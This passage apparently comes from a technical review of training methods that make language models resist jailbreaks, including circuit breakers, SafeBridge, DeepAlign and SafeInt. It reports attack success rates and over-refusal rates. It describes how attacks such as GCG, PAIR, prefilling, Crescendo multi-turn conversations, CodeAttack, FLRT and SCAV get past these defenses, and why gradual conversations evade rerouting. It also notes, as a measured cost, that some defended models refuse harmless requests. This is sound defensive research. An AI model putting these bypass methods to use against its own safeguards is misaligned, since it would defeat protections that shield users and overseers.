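Here $A$ is a list of ten words such as "sure", "yes" and "glad". The scores were highest in later layers. The researchers trained the highest-scoring layer to produce harmful answers and used the resulting model to generate many varied examples. They then returned to the original model and trained it to make those examples less likely, changing only layers 29 and 30 in Mistral-7B. The loss was

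$$L = \sum \log P(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x) + \lambda L_{\text{random}} + \beta L_{\text{KL}}$$

The second term trains the model to give harmless replies to the harmful prompts, and the third keeps its output on ordinary text close to what it was before. All three terms depend on the final output, so the method is output training restricted to a few layers, not intermediate supervision.

The results were mixed. On Mistral-7B, the average harmfulness score fell from 3.88 to 3.22 under GCG and from 4.42 to 3.65 under PAIR, but the attack success rate rose from 41.35% to 58.65% under GCG and from 62.5% to 75% under PAIR. An appendix table swaps the GCG and PAIR results, but 58.65% matches 61 of the 104 prompts in the GCG test, so the main table's order is probably correct. On Llama-2, success rates fell slightly for GCG and PAIR but rose from 62% to 70% for DeepInception. One possible explanation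 is that the edited models refused less often but gave less harmful answers on average. "Sure" is a common opening for a harmful answer, but a model made less likely to say it can still comply without it.

### Reinforcement learning at the exits of an image encoder

In *Layer-wise Alignment*, Bachu, Shayegani and colleagues (2025) studied exits in models that read both images and text. In LLaVA-1.5, an image encoder turns a picture into features, and a small projection network converts these into input for the language model, which writes the answer. LLaVA normally uses features from the encoder's second-to-last layer. When they took features from other layers instead, the model often answered harmful requests that it normally refused. The pictures were harmless, and the requests were plain text with no adversarial suffix.

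They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes well-scored responses more likely while limiting the size of each update. For encoder layer $l$, the loss was

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(-K\hat A,\; -\operatorname{clip}(K, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\right)\right], \qquad K = \frac{\pi(y \mid P(e_l), e_T)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid P(e_l), e_T)}$$

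where $y$ is the response, $P(e_l)$ are the projected image features, $e_T$ is the text and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model before the update. $\hat A$ measures how much better the response scored than expected. The only change from ordinary PPO is that the features come from layer $l$ instead of the usual layer. The table gives attack success rates before and after training, averaged over groups of exits:

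| Encoder layers | Custom prompts | Held-out red-team prompts | AdvBench with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.4% → 45.2% | 53.8% → 18.4% | 83.3% → 67.9% |
| 9–16 | 70.0% → 47.5% | 49.3% → 9.6% | 53.5% → 37.8% |
| 17–24 | 48.5% → 21.3% | 48.6% → 3.5% | 51.2% → 21.6% |
| All | 64.6% → 38.0% | 50.6% → 10.5% | 62.7% → 42.4% |

The largest improvement was on the red-team prompts, which came from the same source as the training prompts. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same data reduced the rate on the custom prompts only to 55.1%. The share of XSTest prompts refused fell slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, so over-refusal did not explain the gains. However, some of the new answers were not clear refusals. When asked how to make a bomb, the model at one exit replied that it was not sure what the user was asking.

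Bachu and colleagues froze the encoder and the projection network, so the features stayed the same and the language model learned to handle them. The results therefore do not show that supervising an encoder layer improves its features. The picture's features also had no harm to represent, because the harmful content was in the text. The researchers' explanation is that features from an unfamiliar layer put the language model outside the conditions of its safety training. Training on those features repaired some of the damage. Bachu and colleagues trained for each exit separately and left joint training to future work, partly because they thought it might weaken safety at individual layers.

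### The same preference loss at four depths

The most direct test is *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which used Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. Ouro is a family of looped language models, which pass their hidden states through the same stack of layers several times. The output head can read an answer after each pass. Ouro makes four passes, and depth here means the number of passes completed.

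Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on safety data with a loss at depth 4. They then continued with pairs of preferred and rejected responses, $y^+$ and $y^-$, to a prompt $x$. At depth $d$, the DPO loss is

$$p_d = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[r_d(y^+) - r_d(y^-)\right]\right), \qquad r_d(y) = \log\frac{\pi^{(d)}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{(d)}_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi^{(d)}$ gives the probability of a response read out at depth $d$ and $\pi^{(d)}_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. $r_d$ therefore measures how much training has raised a response's probability. Ordinary DPO minimized $p_4$. A version called LoopDPO minimized the average of $p_1$ to $p_4$, with the same data, learning rate and number of training passes.

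Wang and colleagues tested the models with GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on four sets of harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates at each depth, including those for SafeBridge, their own method:

| Model and training | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, original | 29.91% | 48.94% | 61.79% | 61.10% | 50.44% |
| 1.4B, fine-tuned | 20.52% | 3.27% | 28.80% | 42.49% | 23.77% |
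| 1.4B, DPO | 19.18% | 2.72% | 26.89% | 35.44% | 21.06% |
| 1.4B, LoopDPO | 19.75% | 3.24% | 25.99% | 38.59% | 21.89% |
| 1.4B, SafeBridge | 12.07% | 0.98% | 1.05% | 4.16% | 4.56% |
| 2.6B, original | 48.09% | 70.18% | 72.89% | 71.47% | 65.66% |
| 2.6B, fine-tuned | 34.50% | 42.51% | 62.91% | 43.69% | 45.90% |
| 2.6B, DPO | 33.52% | 47.01% | 61.60% | 37.58% | 44.93% |
| 2.6B, LoopDPO | 33.27% | 42.69% | 62.19% | 42.62% | 45.19% |
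| 2.6B, SafeBridge | 14.13% | 7.66% | 9.35% | 8.26% | 9.85% |

In the original models, jailbreaks worked much better at depths 3 and 4 than at depth 1, so extra passes did not make the models safer under attack. Harmful requests without a jailbreak did not succeed more often at greater depth. In the smaller model, they succeeded 25.9% of the time at depth 1 and 24.4% at depth 4.

Supervising all four depths was no better overall than supervising only the last. LoopDPO did worse than DPO at depth 4 in both models, perhaps because that depth had only a quarter of the weight in the loss. It did better than DPO at depth 2 of the larger model, but only matched the fine-tuned model that both methods started from.

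This is good evidence that attaching a safety loss at more depths does not by itself make it effective. It is weaker evidence about intermediate supervision in general, because DPO itself had little effect to extend to other depths. In the smaller model, it lowered the average only from 23.77% to 21.06%.

The training data may explain the weak effect. Of the 73,907 pairs, only 10,813 contrasted a safe response with an unsafe one. In another 32,656 pairs, both responses were unsafe, and training can lower the DPO loss on these by making one harmful response more likely than the other. Attaching the same loss at four depths repeats this problem at each depth.

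The results at depth 2 also show that an exit can appear safe for the wrong reason. After DPO, jailbreaks against the smaller model succeeded only 2.72% of the time at this depth, but the model also refused 63.2% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 1.6% at depth 4. Fine-tuning had already produced this pattern, even though it applied no training loss at depth 2. The same exit refused only 9.2% of OR-Bench-Hard, another set of harmless requests that look harmful. It may have been reacting to the alarming keywords in XSTest.

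### How SafeBridge works

SafeBridge supervises depths 2, 3 and 4, and changes both the model and the loss. In a looped model, every depth uses the same weights, so an update meant for one depth also affects the others. SafeBridge therefore gives each supervised depth a few parameters of its own. If layer $k$ produces the output $u$ at depth $d$, the next layer receives

$$z = u \odot \left[1 + \tanh(a_{d,k})\right] + b_{d,k}$$

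where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $a_{d,k}$ and $b_{d,k}$ are learned vectors. This scales each entry by a factor between 0 and 2 and then shifts it. SafeBridge also adds a copy of the hidden state from depth 2 to later depths:

$$h^{(d)} = \operatorname{Norm}\left(z^{(d)} + \tanh(v_d) \odot h^{(2)}\right)$$

Here $z^{(d)}$ is the output of the last layer at depth $d$, and the learned vector $v_d$ controls how much of the copy is added. Wang and colleagues call this a bridge and chose depth 2 because it was relatively safe. The exit at depth 2 also refused many harmless XSTest prompts, so the copy may carry a general tendency to refuse as well as information about harm. Together, these additions increase the parameter count by about 0.02%.

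The loss uses a label $\eta$ for each response, $+1$ if it is safe and $-1$ if it is unsafe:

$$q_d(y) = \eta\,\beta\, r_d(y), \qquad b_d(y) = \log\left(1 + e^{1 - q_d(y)}\right)$$

$$\ell_d = (1-\alpha)\,p_d + \alpha\left[b_d(y^+) + b_d(y^-)\right]$$

The term $b_d(y)$ falls when a safe response becomes more likely or an unsafe one becomes less likely. If both responses in a pair are unsafe, $p_d$ still favors one of them, but the two $b_d$ terms train the model to make both less likely. With $\alpha = 0.85$, the safety labels get most of the weight.

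SafeBridge combines the depths in two ways. One is the plain average of the $\ell_d$, called $U$. The other, $E$, applies a smooth version of the maximum to each type of loss separately:

$$\operatorname{SM}_\tau(w) = \tau \log\left(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{d=2}^{4} e^{w_d/\tau}\right)$$

With the setting $\tau = 0.1$ and losses of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0, about 99% of the gradient's weight goes to the depth with the largest loss. $E$ thus concentrates training on the weakest exit, while $U$ keeps some pressure on all of them. A final term penalizes a fall in safety from one depth to the next:

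$$F = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{y \in \{y^+,\, y^-\}}\;\sum_{d=2}^{3} \tau\log\left(1 + e^{(q_d(y) - q_{d+1}(y))/\tau}\right)$$

No gradient passes through $q_d$ here, so training can't reduce the penalty by making the earlier depth less safe. The total loss is $\frac{1}{2}(E + U) + 0.25F$.

### Which parts of SafeBridge matter

Wang and colleagues removed one part of SafeBridge at a time from the smaller model and tested it on JailbreakBench, one of the four sets of requests. The last column is the share of cases where the model gave a safe response at one depth and a harmful one at the next:

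| Version | Average attack success | Worst depth | Safe, then harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SafeBridge | 4.40% | 11.92% | 1.83% |
| Without safety labels | 20.83% | 29.67% | 4.08% |
| Without depth-specific parameters | 15.35% | 25.25% | 3.17% |
| Without $U$ | 9.13% | 15.33% | 6.17% |
| Without the bridge | 7.69% | 15.83% | 7.17% |
| Without $E$ | 6.75% | 18.42% | 2.46% |
| Without $F$ | 5.19% | 13.83% | 3.29% |

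The safety labels made the largest difference. Without them, the model still had losses at three depths, separate parameters for each depth and the bridge, but its attack success rate was close to DPO's average of 21.06% across all four sets. Removing the depth-specific parameters more than tripled the full model's rate, so the labels were not enough by themselves.

The comparison still lacks the version most relevant to intermediate supervision, SafeBridge's labeled loss applied at depth 4 alone. SafeDPO, a baseline that uses safety labels and supervises only depth 4, had average rates of 20.85% and 44.30% in the two models. But it uses the labels to drop pairs with two unsafe responses and to reorder the rest, while SafeBridge scores every response against its own label. SafeBridge's advantage could therefore come from its loss, the added depths or both.

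SafeBridge's effect on over-refusal varied by depth. The table gives the share of harmless requests that the smaller model refused:

| Training | XSTest, depth 2 | XSTest, depth 3 | XSTest, depth 4 | OR-Bench-Hard, depth 2 | OR-Bench-Hard, depth 3 | OR-Bench-Hard, depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.6% | 9.2% | 10.0% | 4.4% | 8.2% | 10.1% |
| DPO | 63.2% | 21.2% | 1.6% | 9.2% | 11.8% | 4.4% |
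| SafeDPO | 62.8% | 32.8% | 4.4% | 10.2% | 26.1% | 12.1% |
| SafeBridge | 51.6% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 11.2% | 22.8% | 14.1% |

At depth 4, SafeBridge refused more than three times as many harmless requests as DPO on both sets. In the larger model, refusals at that depth rose from 2.8% to 10.4% on XSTest and from 3.5% to 8.6% on OR-Bench-Hard. These rates are broadly similar to those of the original models, and attack success fell by much more, so a greater tendency to refuse is unlikely to fully explain the drop in attack success. But the model still refused half of the XSTest prompts at depth 2, even though that depth was supervised directly, which suggests that training with this loss did not enable that exit to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones with similar words. Wang and colleagues report no over-refusal rates for LoopDPO.

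### Attacks built for the original model

According to the appendix, Wang and colleagues searched for jailbreaks against each depth of Ouro once, which gave 48 sets of prompts per model size, and reused those sets on every trained version. The paper's "matched" attacks therefore match the depth but not the trained model. All the attacks on SafeBridge are transferred, and none is adaptive.

These attacks were much less effective on the trained models. In the original 1.4B model, jailbreaks raised the success rate from 29.1% for plain requests to 50.4%. The rate rose only from 17.7% to 21.1% after DPO, and from 3.9% to 4.6% with SafeBridge. In the larger model, the increase was 35 points originally, 8 with DPO and 5 with SafeBridge. This is probably because a prompt tuned to one set of weights often works less well on another. GCG was especially limited because each set of requests shared a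 single suffix.

In this test, the model trained with SafeBridge refused many more plain harmful requests than the one trained with DPO, and it resisted prompts that had worked on the model it came from. But an attacker with SafeBridge's weights could run GCG directly against them, and one who could only query the model could run PAIR on it. The reported 4.56% and 9.85% do not measure how often such attacks would succeed.

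Giving the attacker several attempts made GCG much more successful against SafeBridge. When Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of its versions for the four source depths worked, GCG's success rate was 15.0% in the smaller model and 26.3% in the larger one. These prompts were still transferred, so the test can't establish whether SafeBridge has the same weakness as Mustafa and colleagues' image classifier, which seemed robust until other researchers searched harder for attacks on it.

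### What looped models leave undecided

Looped models reuse the same weights at every depth, which affects both the failure of LoopDPO and the success of SafeBridge. A loss at depth 2 also trains the weights that compute the final answer at depth 4, whereas a loss at layer 8 of an ordinary 32-layer model trains only the first eight layers. SafeBridge improved safety even at depth 1, which had no loss of its own. The smaller model answered 15.0% of plain harmful requests there with SafeBridge, compared with 33.9% with DPO.

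The exits also differ because a looped model has used its entire stack of layers even at depth 1, while an ordinary model has done only a quarter of its computation by layer 8. Early supervision in an ordinary model therefore carries a greater risk of information collapse, the loss of details that later layers need. So an ordinary model might benefit less than Ouro from a SafeBridge-style loss. But it might benefit more than Ouro did from a uniform loss, since its layers have separate weights and can adapt separately.

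The effect of model size is also uncertain. With SafeBridge, attacks succeeded about twice as often on the 2.6B model as on the 1.4B model, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Both are much smaller than the leading chat models, which may already represent harm better and so benefit less from a loss that teaches models to represent it.

Layer-specific Editing, LoopDPO and SafeBridge all train the probability of particular responses at their exits. A model could satisfy such a loss either by representing harm or by learning a shortcut to refusal words, and attack success rates can't distinguish the two. Telling them apart would take both probes at each exit, trained on requests with matching forms, and Zhao, Huang and colleagues' "Certainly" or "No" test. Circuit breakers act directly on hidden states instead of using refusal text as a target, but they need the same tests.

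## What happens when a loss reshapes the hidden states of harmful requests?

A loss that pushes the hidden states of harmful text away from their usual positions can greatly reduce the success of single-prompt jailbreaks. Circuit breakers, the best-known method of this kind, cut the average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 38.1% to 3.8%. Multi-turn conversations and stronger searches for attacks later succeeded far more often, and the same model refused over half of a set of harmless requests that look harmful. In tests by its developers, a method that also specifies where the hidden states should move resisted the stronger searches and caused fewer of these refusals.

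### How circuit breakers work

Attackers can disguise a request in many ways, but *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* argues that the internal states that produce a harmful answer don't depend on the attack. Disrupting those states should therefore stop the answer whichever attack is used.

Training starts from a chat model and a frozen copy of it, and uses two sets of text. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful requests and answers, which an uncensored language model wrote. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and prompts from XSTest, and for Llama-3 it also contains refusals. Both models read the same text. If $h$ is the frozen copy's hidden state at some token and layer, and $h'$ is the trained model's, the two losses are

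$$L_{\text{reroute}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right), \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \|h - h'\|$$

The rerouting loss applies to harmful text. It is the cosine similarity between the old and new hidden states, with negative values set to zero. The retain loss applies to harmless text and penalizes any change in the hidden states.

Suppose a hidden state has only two entries and the original state for a harmful answer is $(3, 4)$. If training moves it to $(4, 3)$, the cosine is $(3 \times 4 + 4 \times 3)/(5 \times 5) = 0.96$, so the loss has barely changed from its starting value of 1. If training moves it to $(4, -3)$, the cosine is $(12 - 12)/25 = 0$ and the loss is zero. The loss is also zero at $(-4, 3)$, at $(8, -6)$, and at $(-3, -4)$, where the cosine is negative. The loss therefore pushes the state away from its original direction but doesn't specify any safe content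 to replace it. In a real model whose hidden states have 4,096 entries, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so replacing the state with random noise would reduce the loss to almost zero.

The weights of the two losses change over the $T$ training steps:

$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right) L_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

For Llama-3, $\alpha$ is 10 and $T$ is 150. The rerouting loss starts with a weight of almost 10 and the retain loss with a weight of almost 0. Halfway through training, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. Training therefore focuses at first on disrupting harmful states, then gives more weight to keeping harmless ones in place.

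Both losses use the hidden states at layers 10 and 20 of the 32-layer model. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU and updated only LoRA adapters, which were added to every layer up to layer 20. The layers above were unchanged, so they receive states unlike any they were trained to process. This probably explains why an interrupted answer can turn into garbled text instead of a refusal. The researchers counted such improbable text as a refusal, along with the usual refusal phrases.

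If a model already refuses harmful requests, those requests may put it into a refusing state, and the loss would then disrupt the refusal. The researchers therefore removed the request from some examples and kept only the harmful answer. They also added refusals to the retain set, which protected the existing behavior. Without these refusals, the model became somewhat more resistant to attack but less capable.

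The researchers also tried training the model to move the states toward a random vector. Training did not converge when the vector was fixed. Drawing a new random vector with positive entries at each step worked, but left the model less robust than the cosine loss did. The researchers suggested a refusal direction as a more meaningful target but did not test it.

To check that the loss had its intended effect, they gave the trained model the opening words of a harmful answer and compared its hidden states with the original model's. The states had hardly changed at layer 5, but their directions were very different from layer 10 onward, even before the model had generated any words itself. The state vectors were also often much longer, although neither loss directly encourages this on harmful text.

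### Results against single prompts

The researchers tested two models on requests from HarmBench, and compared circuit breakers on Mistral with adversarial training against GCG. These are some of the attack success rates:

| Attack | Llama-3 | Llama-3, circuit breakers | Mistral | Mistral, adversarial training | Mistral, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 1.2% | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% |
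| PAIR | 18.7% | 7.5% | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 2.5% | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 3.3% | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% |
| Average of ten tests | 38.1% | 3.8% | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% |

Adversarial training worked best against GCG, the attack it trained on, but did much worse against PAIR and prefilling. It also lowered Mistral's MT-Bench score from 7.60 to 6.00, while circuit breakers left it at 7.53. The prefilling results show that a loss at middle layers can also protect an answer beyond its first few tokens. The rerouting loss covers the tokens of the harmful answer as well as the request, so an attacker can no longer bypass the defense by replacing the model's opening words.

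These gains do not show that circuit breakers act on a single general representation of harm. The researchers split the harmful training data into six categories, trained a model on each and tested it on the others. Each model resisted requests from its own category well, but its resistance to other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the one it was trained on. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities protected against other categories more than training on cybercrime did. If the loss had disrupted a signal common to all harmful requests, the choice of training category should have mattered less.

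Much of the benefit may not require changing the hidden states. The researchers also trained probes on the same data and stopped the original model whenever a probe flagged a token. They set the threshold so that over-refusal matched the circuit-breaker model's. Across five tests on Llama-3, the average attack success rate fell from 32.6% to 9.0% with a linear probe and 6.8% with a small neural network, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. The attacks did not target the probes, so the probes' figures are probably too favorable.

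### Conversations that seem harmless at every turn

The original tests covered single-turn requests. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3 with Crescendo, an attack that begins with innocent questions and builds each new one on the model's previous answers. One language model ran 20 attacks of up to ten turns for each of ten harmful goals, and another judged the results. The attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time, only slightly less often than against the original Llama-3.

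The 54.2% and the earlier 3.8% were measured with different requests, judges and numbers of attempts. The automated judge's ratings of success also sometimes differed from the researchers'. But the original and circuit-breaker models were compared on the same multi-turn test, and the circuit breakers helped very little. Gradient masking may partly explain GCG's low success rate in the single-turn tests, but not PAIR's, because PAIR, like Crescendo, uses no gradients.

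To find out why the defense failed, Bullwinkel and colleagues studied five successful conversations that they had conducted and checked by hand. They kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied the text before it, using the whole conversation, only the last few turns, or a direct request for the same content. Any change in the answer's hidden states then had to come from the context.

To tell harmful states from harmless ones, the researchers trained probes on 2,400 examples from each of the two datasets used to train the circuit breakers. The probes took hidden states from layer 20 of the circuit-breaker model and the last layer of the original model as input. On new single-turn examples, they classified at least 99.7% of tokens correctly.

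When the answer followed a direct request, its hidden states lay near those of the harmful training examples. When the same answer followed the full conversation, its states lay near those of the harmless examples, and the probes classified most of its tokens as harmless. In most of the conversations, restoring just one earlier turn sharply reduced the share of tokens that the probes classified as harmful.

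This suggests how the attack gets past circuit breakers. Rerouting depends on a state resembling the harmful states from training. In a gradual conversation, no single question looks harmful, so the states stay in the harmless region, where the retain loss has trained the model to leave them unchanged. The probes gave nearly the same readings when the researchers put all the earlier turns into a single user message, so the chat format made almost no difference.

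Five conversations are a small sample, and the probes were trained only on single-turn text. The model may still have represented the harm in a direction the probes could not detect, as happened in *False Sense of Security*. The circuit breakers were trained on the same data, so they would have had a similar weakness. Adding multi-turn examples to the harmful set is an obvious fix, but it would weaken the claim that the method works regardless of the attack.

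### Stronger attacks within a single prompt

Circuit breakers also proved less robust to some single-prompt attacks than the first results had suggested. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Align in Depth*, tested them as a baseline for their own method, DeepAlign, using 520 harmful requests from AdvBench. The table shows attack success rates on Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Attack | No defense | Circuit breakers | DeepAlign |
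|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 30.19% | 1.73% | 0.77% |
| CipherChat | 16.54% | 0% | 0% |
| CodeAttack | 89.81% | 45.19% | 0% |
| FLRT | 94.61% | 80.96% | 5.96% |
| SCAV | 66.92% | 59.23% | 7.88% |

CipherChat asks for the answer in a code such as Morse, and CodeAttack hides the request in a programming task. FLRT searches for a long prompt that makes the target model's hidden states resemble those of a copy fine-tuned to comply. SCAV changes the hidden states directly. The original evaluation had included an attack that also changed them directly, but it succeeded only 8.7% of the time, so the result depended heavily on how the attacker chose what to change.

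The FLRT test checked the model's output every five steps for up to 3,000 steps and counted the attack as successful if any check found a harmful answer. That gives the attacker up to 600 chances per request, which may be more than a real service would allow. However, DeepAlign did much better on the same test.

Schwinn had already reported 100% success against both circuit-breaker models in a stronger test with full access to their internals. But three other models did equally badly, and Schwinn calls such access unrealistic for proprietary models. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports a result more favorable to rerouting. Fixed edits to hidden states recovered abilities that other models had been trained to hide, but did not restore coherent text in a circuit-broken model, because the rerouting took effect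 again on every pass through the network.

### Giving the hidden states a destination

DeepAlign moves hidden states toward a harmless answer, rather than in any direction away from harm. To define that direction, Zhang and colleagues had a chat model rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one, keeping the wording and structure as close as possible. The model then answered the new request. A separate safety classifier removed any pair that was still harmful.

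During training, the model reads the original harmful request and the first part of a harmful answer, followed by the rest of the harmless answer. This simulates a response that starts badly and has to recover, much like the safety recovery examples of Qi and colleagues. For each token that the loss covers, let $b$ be the frozen model's state in this harmful context and $s$ its state in the fully harmless conversation. The loss is

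$$L_{\text{detoxify}} = -\cos(h',\, s - b)$$

In the two-entry example, let $b$ be $(3, 4)$ and the harmless state $s$ be $(4, -3)$. The target direction is $s - b = (1, -7)$. Its cosine with the harmless state is 0.71, and its cosine with the opposite state, $(-4, 3)$, is $-0.71$. The circuit-breaker loss is the same for both states, while DeepAlign's loss is much lower for the harmless one. But DeepAlign's loss is lowest when the state points along $(1, -7)$, which overshoots the harmless state. Zhang and colleagues suspect that such a direction may not correspond to a meaningful state, and about 0.5% of the model's responses contained nonsense.

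The loss applies to the harmless answer and only the last few tokens of the harmful part. If training removed the signs of harm from the hidden states of every earlier token, the model would have no way to detect that its answer had become harmful. A second loss keeps the hidden states of harmless answers close to their original directions.

DeepAlign's loss uses the hidden states after the last layer, while its trainable weights are in layers 21 to 30. It is therefore not intermediate supervision in the strict sense. It is still informative about what a hidden-state loss should aim for, because Zhang and colleagues changed the target while keeping the layers and the rest of the training fixed:

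| Where the loss sends harmful states | CodeAttack | SCAV | FLRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from harmful and toward harmless | 0% | 7.88% | 2% |
| Toward harmless only | 53.46% | 8.84% | 92% |
| Away from harmful only | 13.26% | 72.11% | 80% |
| Away from harmful and toward a refusal | 0% | 63.07% | 76% |

Moving hidden states away from harm was not enough by itself, which is consistent with the weaknesses of circuit breakers. Moving them toward a refusal stopped CodeAttack completely but left the model vulnerable to SCAV and FLRT, which both manipulate or match hidden states. A refusal target may concentrate the defense in a single direction, as in the models Arditi and colleagues studied, so an attacker could remove the defense by suppressing that direction. Harmless answers vary with the topic, so using them as the target may leave no single direction to suppress.

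Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference when they used ordinary output training with no hidden-state loss. SCAV succeeded 7.69% of the time against a model that learned to give relevant, harmless answers to harmful requests, and 15.38% of the time against one that learned to refuse. CodeAttack's success rates were 63.84% and 87.69%, respectively. So part of DeepAlign's advantage may come from its training answers rather than its hidden-state loss.

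Another variant omitted the loss that preserves harmless answers. All three attacks failed every time because the model produced only nonsense, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of answer quality, fell from 29.57% to zero. Attack success rates therefore need to be read alongside a measure of usefulness.

Zhang and colleagues also adapted FLRT to DeepAlign by targeting the layers their training had changed and the layers before them. On 100 requests, the adapted attack succeeded at most 7% of the time on Llama-3 and 2% on Llama-2. This is better evidence than SafeBridge's transferred attacks because the search ran against the defended model. But it covers only one family of attack, and none of the six attacks in the preprint spreads a request over a conversation. In a later version for the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested more models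 and reported near-zero or minimal success for nine attacks, with performance on standard tasks falling by under 1%.

Contrastive losses give the state a destination by comparing it with examples. Simko and colleagues proposed one in 2025 that uses triplets. In its general form, a triplet loss takes a state $h'$, an example $p$ that it should resemble and an example $n$ that it should not:

$$L_{\text{triplet}} = \max\left(0,\; \|h' - p\| - \|h' - n\| + m\right)$$

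where $m$ is a margin. With $p = (4, -3)$, $n = (3, 4)$ and a margin of 1, the loss is zero at $(4, -3)$ but 3.93 at $(-4, 3)$, which is perpendicular to $n$ but farther from $p$ than from $n$. Representation bending, another 2025 method, uses modified versions of the circuit-breaker losses.

### Moving jailbreaks toward plain harmful requests

*SafeInt* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) moves the hidden states of jailbreak prompts toward those of undisguised harmful requests. The model's existing refusal behavior should then apply to the jailbreaks too.

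SafeInt leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a small module at layer 12, which edits the hidden state $h$ of the prompt's last token:

$$\tilde h = h + U^\top(Wh + b - Uh)$$

The rows of $U$ define a few directions in hidden-state space. The module replaces the hidden state $h$'s values along those directions with $Wh + b$ and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. Because the replacement depends on $h$, training can make the edit large for jailbreaks and small for other prompts.

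The losses then apply to later layers. Wu and colleagues first trained a classifier at each layer to sort the original model's states into jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and safe requests. One loss trains the module so that the classifier labels jailbreaks as plain harmful requests:

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\log P_{\text{harmful}}(\tilde h_{\text{jailbreak}}) - \log P_{\text{harmful}}(\tilde h_{\text{harmful}})$$

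A contrastive loss also pulls jailbreak states toward those of plain harmful requests and away from both safe requests and their original positions. A reconstruction loss keeps the states of plain harmful and safe requests in place. Wu and colleagues applied the classification and contrastive losses to every layer from 15 to the last in Vicuna-7B, but only to the last layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started out safer.

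The module learned from GCG jailbreaks alone but also worked against other attacks. On 50 AdvBench requests, the success rate on Vicuna fell from 90% to 0% for GCG, from 82% to 2% for AutoDAN, from 54% to 2% for PAIR and from 84% to 8% for TAP. Translating the requests into other languages succeeded 4% of the time, down from 30%. On Llama-2, every attack failed, although the undefended model already resisted several of them. With only 50 requests, a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

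The transfer from GCG to other attacks is encouraging, because GCG's strings of odd tokens look nothing like PAIR's fluent rewrites. Wu and colleagues had predicted this transfer because classifiers trained only on GCG examples also classified AutoDAN and DeepInception prompts correctly more than 90% of the time, at most layers in three models and mainly at middle layers in Vicuna. But the harmful and safe requests came from different datasets, so the classifiers could have relied partly on style, and a loss based on such a classifier would reward the same stylistic differences. SafeInt also depends on the model's existing refusals, so an attack that suppresses refusals after layer 12 might defeat it, as SCAV defeated the refusal-targeted version of DeepAlign.

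### Over-refusal as a cost

"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" measured over-refusal on 500 non-toxic requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral. These increases are modest, and both rates remain below those of adversarially trained Mistral (10.6%) and Claude 3 Opus (20.6%).

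Zhang and colleagues found that circuit breakers increased refusals much more on OR-Bench, whose prompts are harmless but look harmful, than on WildChat. Llama-3 refused 11.89% of OR-Bench prompts without a defense, 53.69% with circuit breakers and 10.09% with DeepAlign. Part of the difference between the two tests comes from scoring, since Zhang and colleagues counted anything other than a direct answer as a refusal, including unrelated text. The content of the prompts probably matters more. Most WildChat requests contain nothing alarming, so a model that refuses prompts because of alarming words could do well there and badly on OR-Bench.

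The shortcut hypothesis predicts this pattern. The increase on new prompts occurred even though the retain set included XSTest. Its inclusion also makes XSTest scores weak evidence of how circuit-breaker models treat unfamiliar harmless requests.

DeepAlign's training data may explain its better result. Each harmful request has a harmless counterpart with nearly the same wording and structure, and the model has to change its states for one and preserve them for the other. It can't satisfy both losses by relying on the form of the request. Wang, Wei and colleagues used this kind of pair to expose shortcuts in their probes, and here the pairs may have kept the model from learning such shortcuts. Training circuit breakers on the same pairs would show how much of the improvement comes from the data and how much from the new target, but nobody has done this.

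### Which layers to train

The methods differ in where they compute the loss and which parameters they train. All the models in this table have 32 layers:

| Method | Loss computed at | Parameters trained |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, Llama-3 | Layers 10 and 20 | Adapters in layers 0 to 20 |
| SafeInt, Vicuna | Layers 15 to the last | A module at layer 12 |
| SafeInt, Llama-2 | Last layer | A module at layer 12 |
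| DeepAlign, Llama-3 | Last layer | Layers 21 to 30 |

Only the first two use intermediate supervision. Zhang and colleagues avoided the earlier layers because removing signs of harm there could make them unavailable to later layers. Circuit breakers do change the earlier layers, so the two designs reflect different assumptions about where a model needs information about harm.

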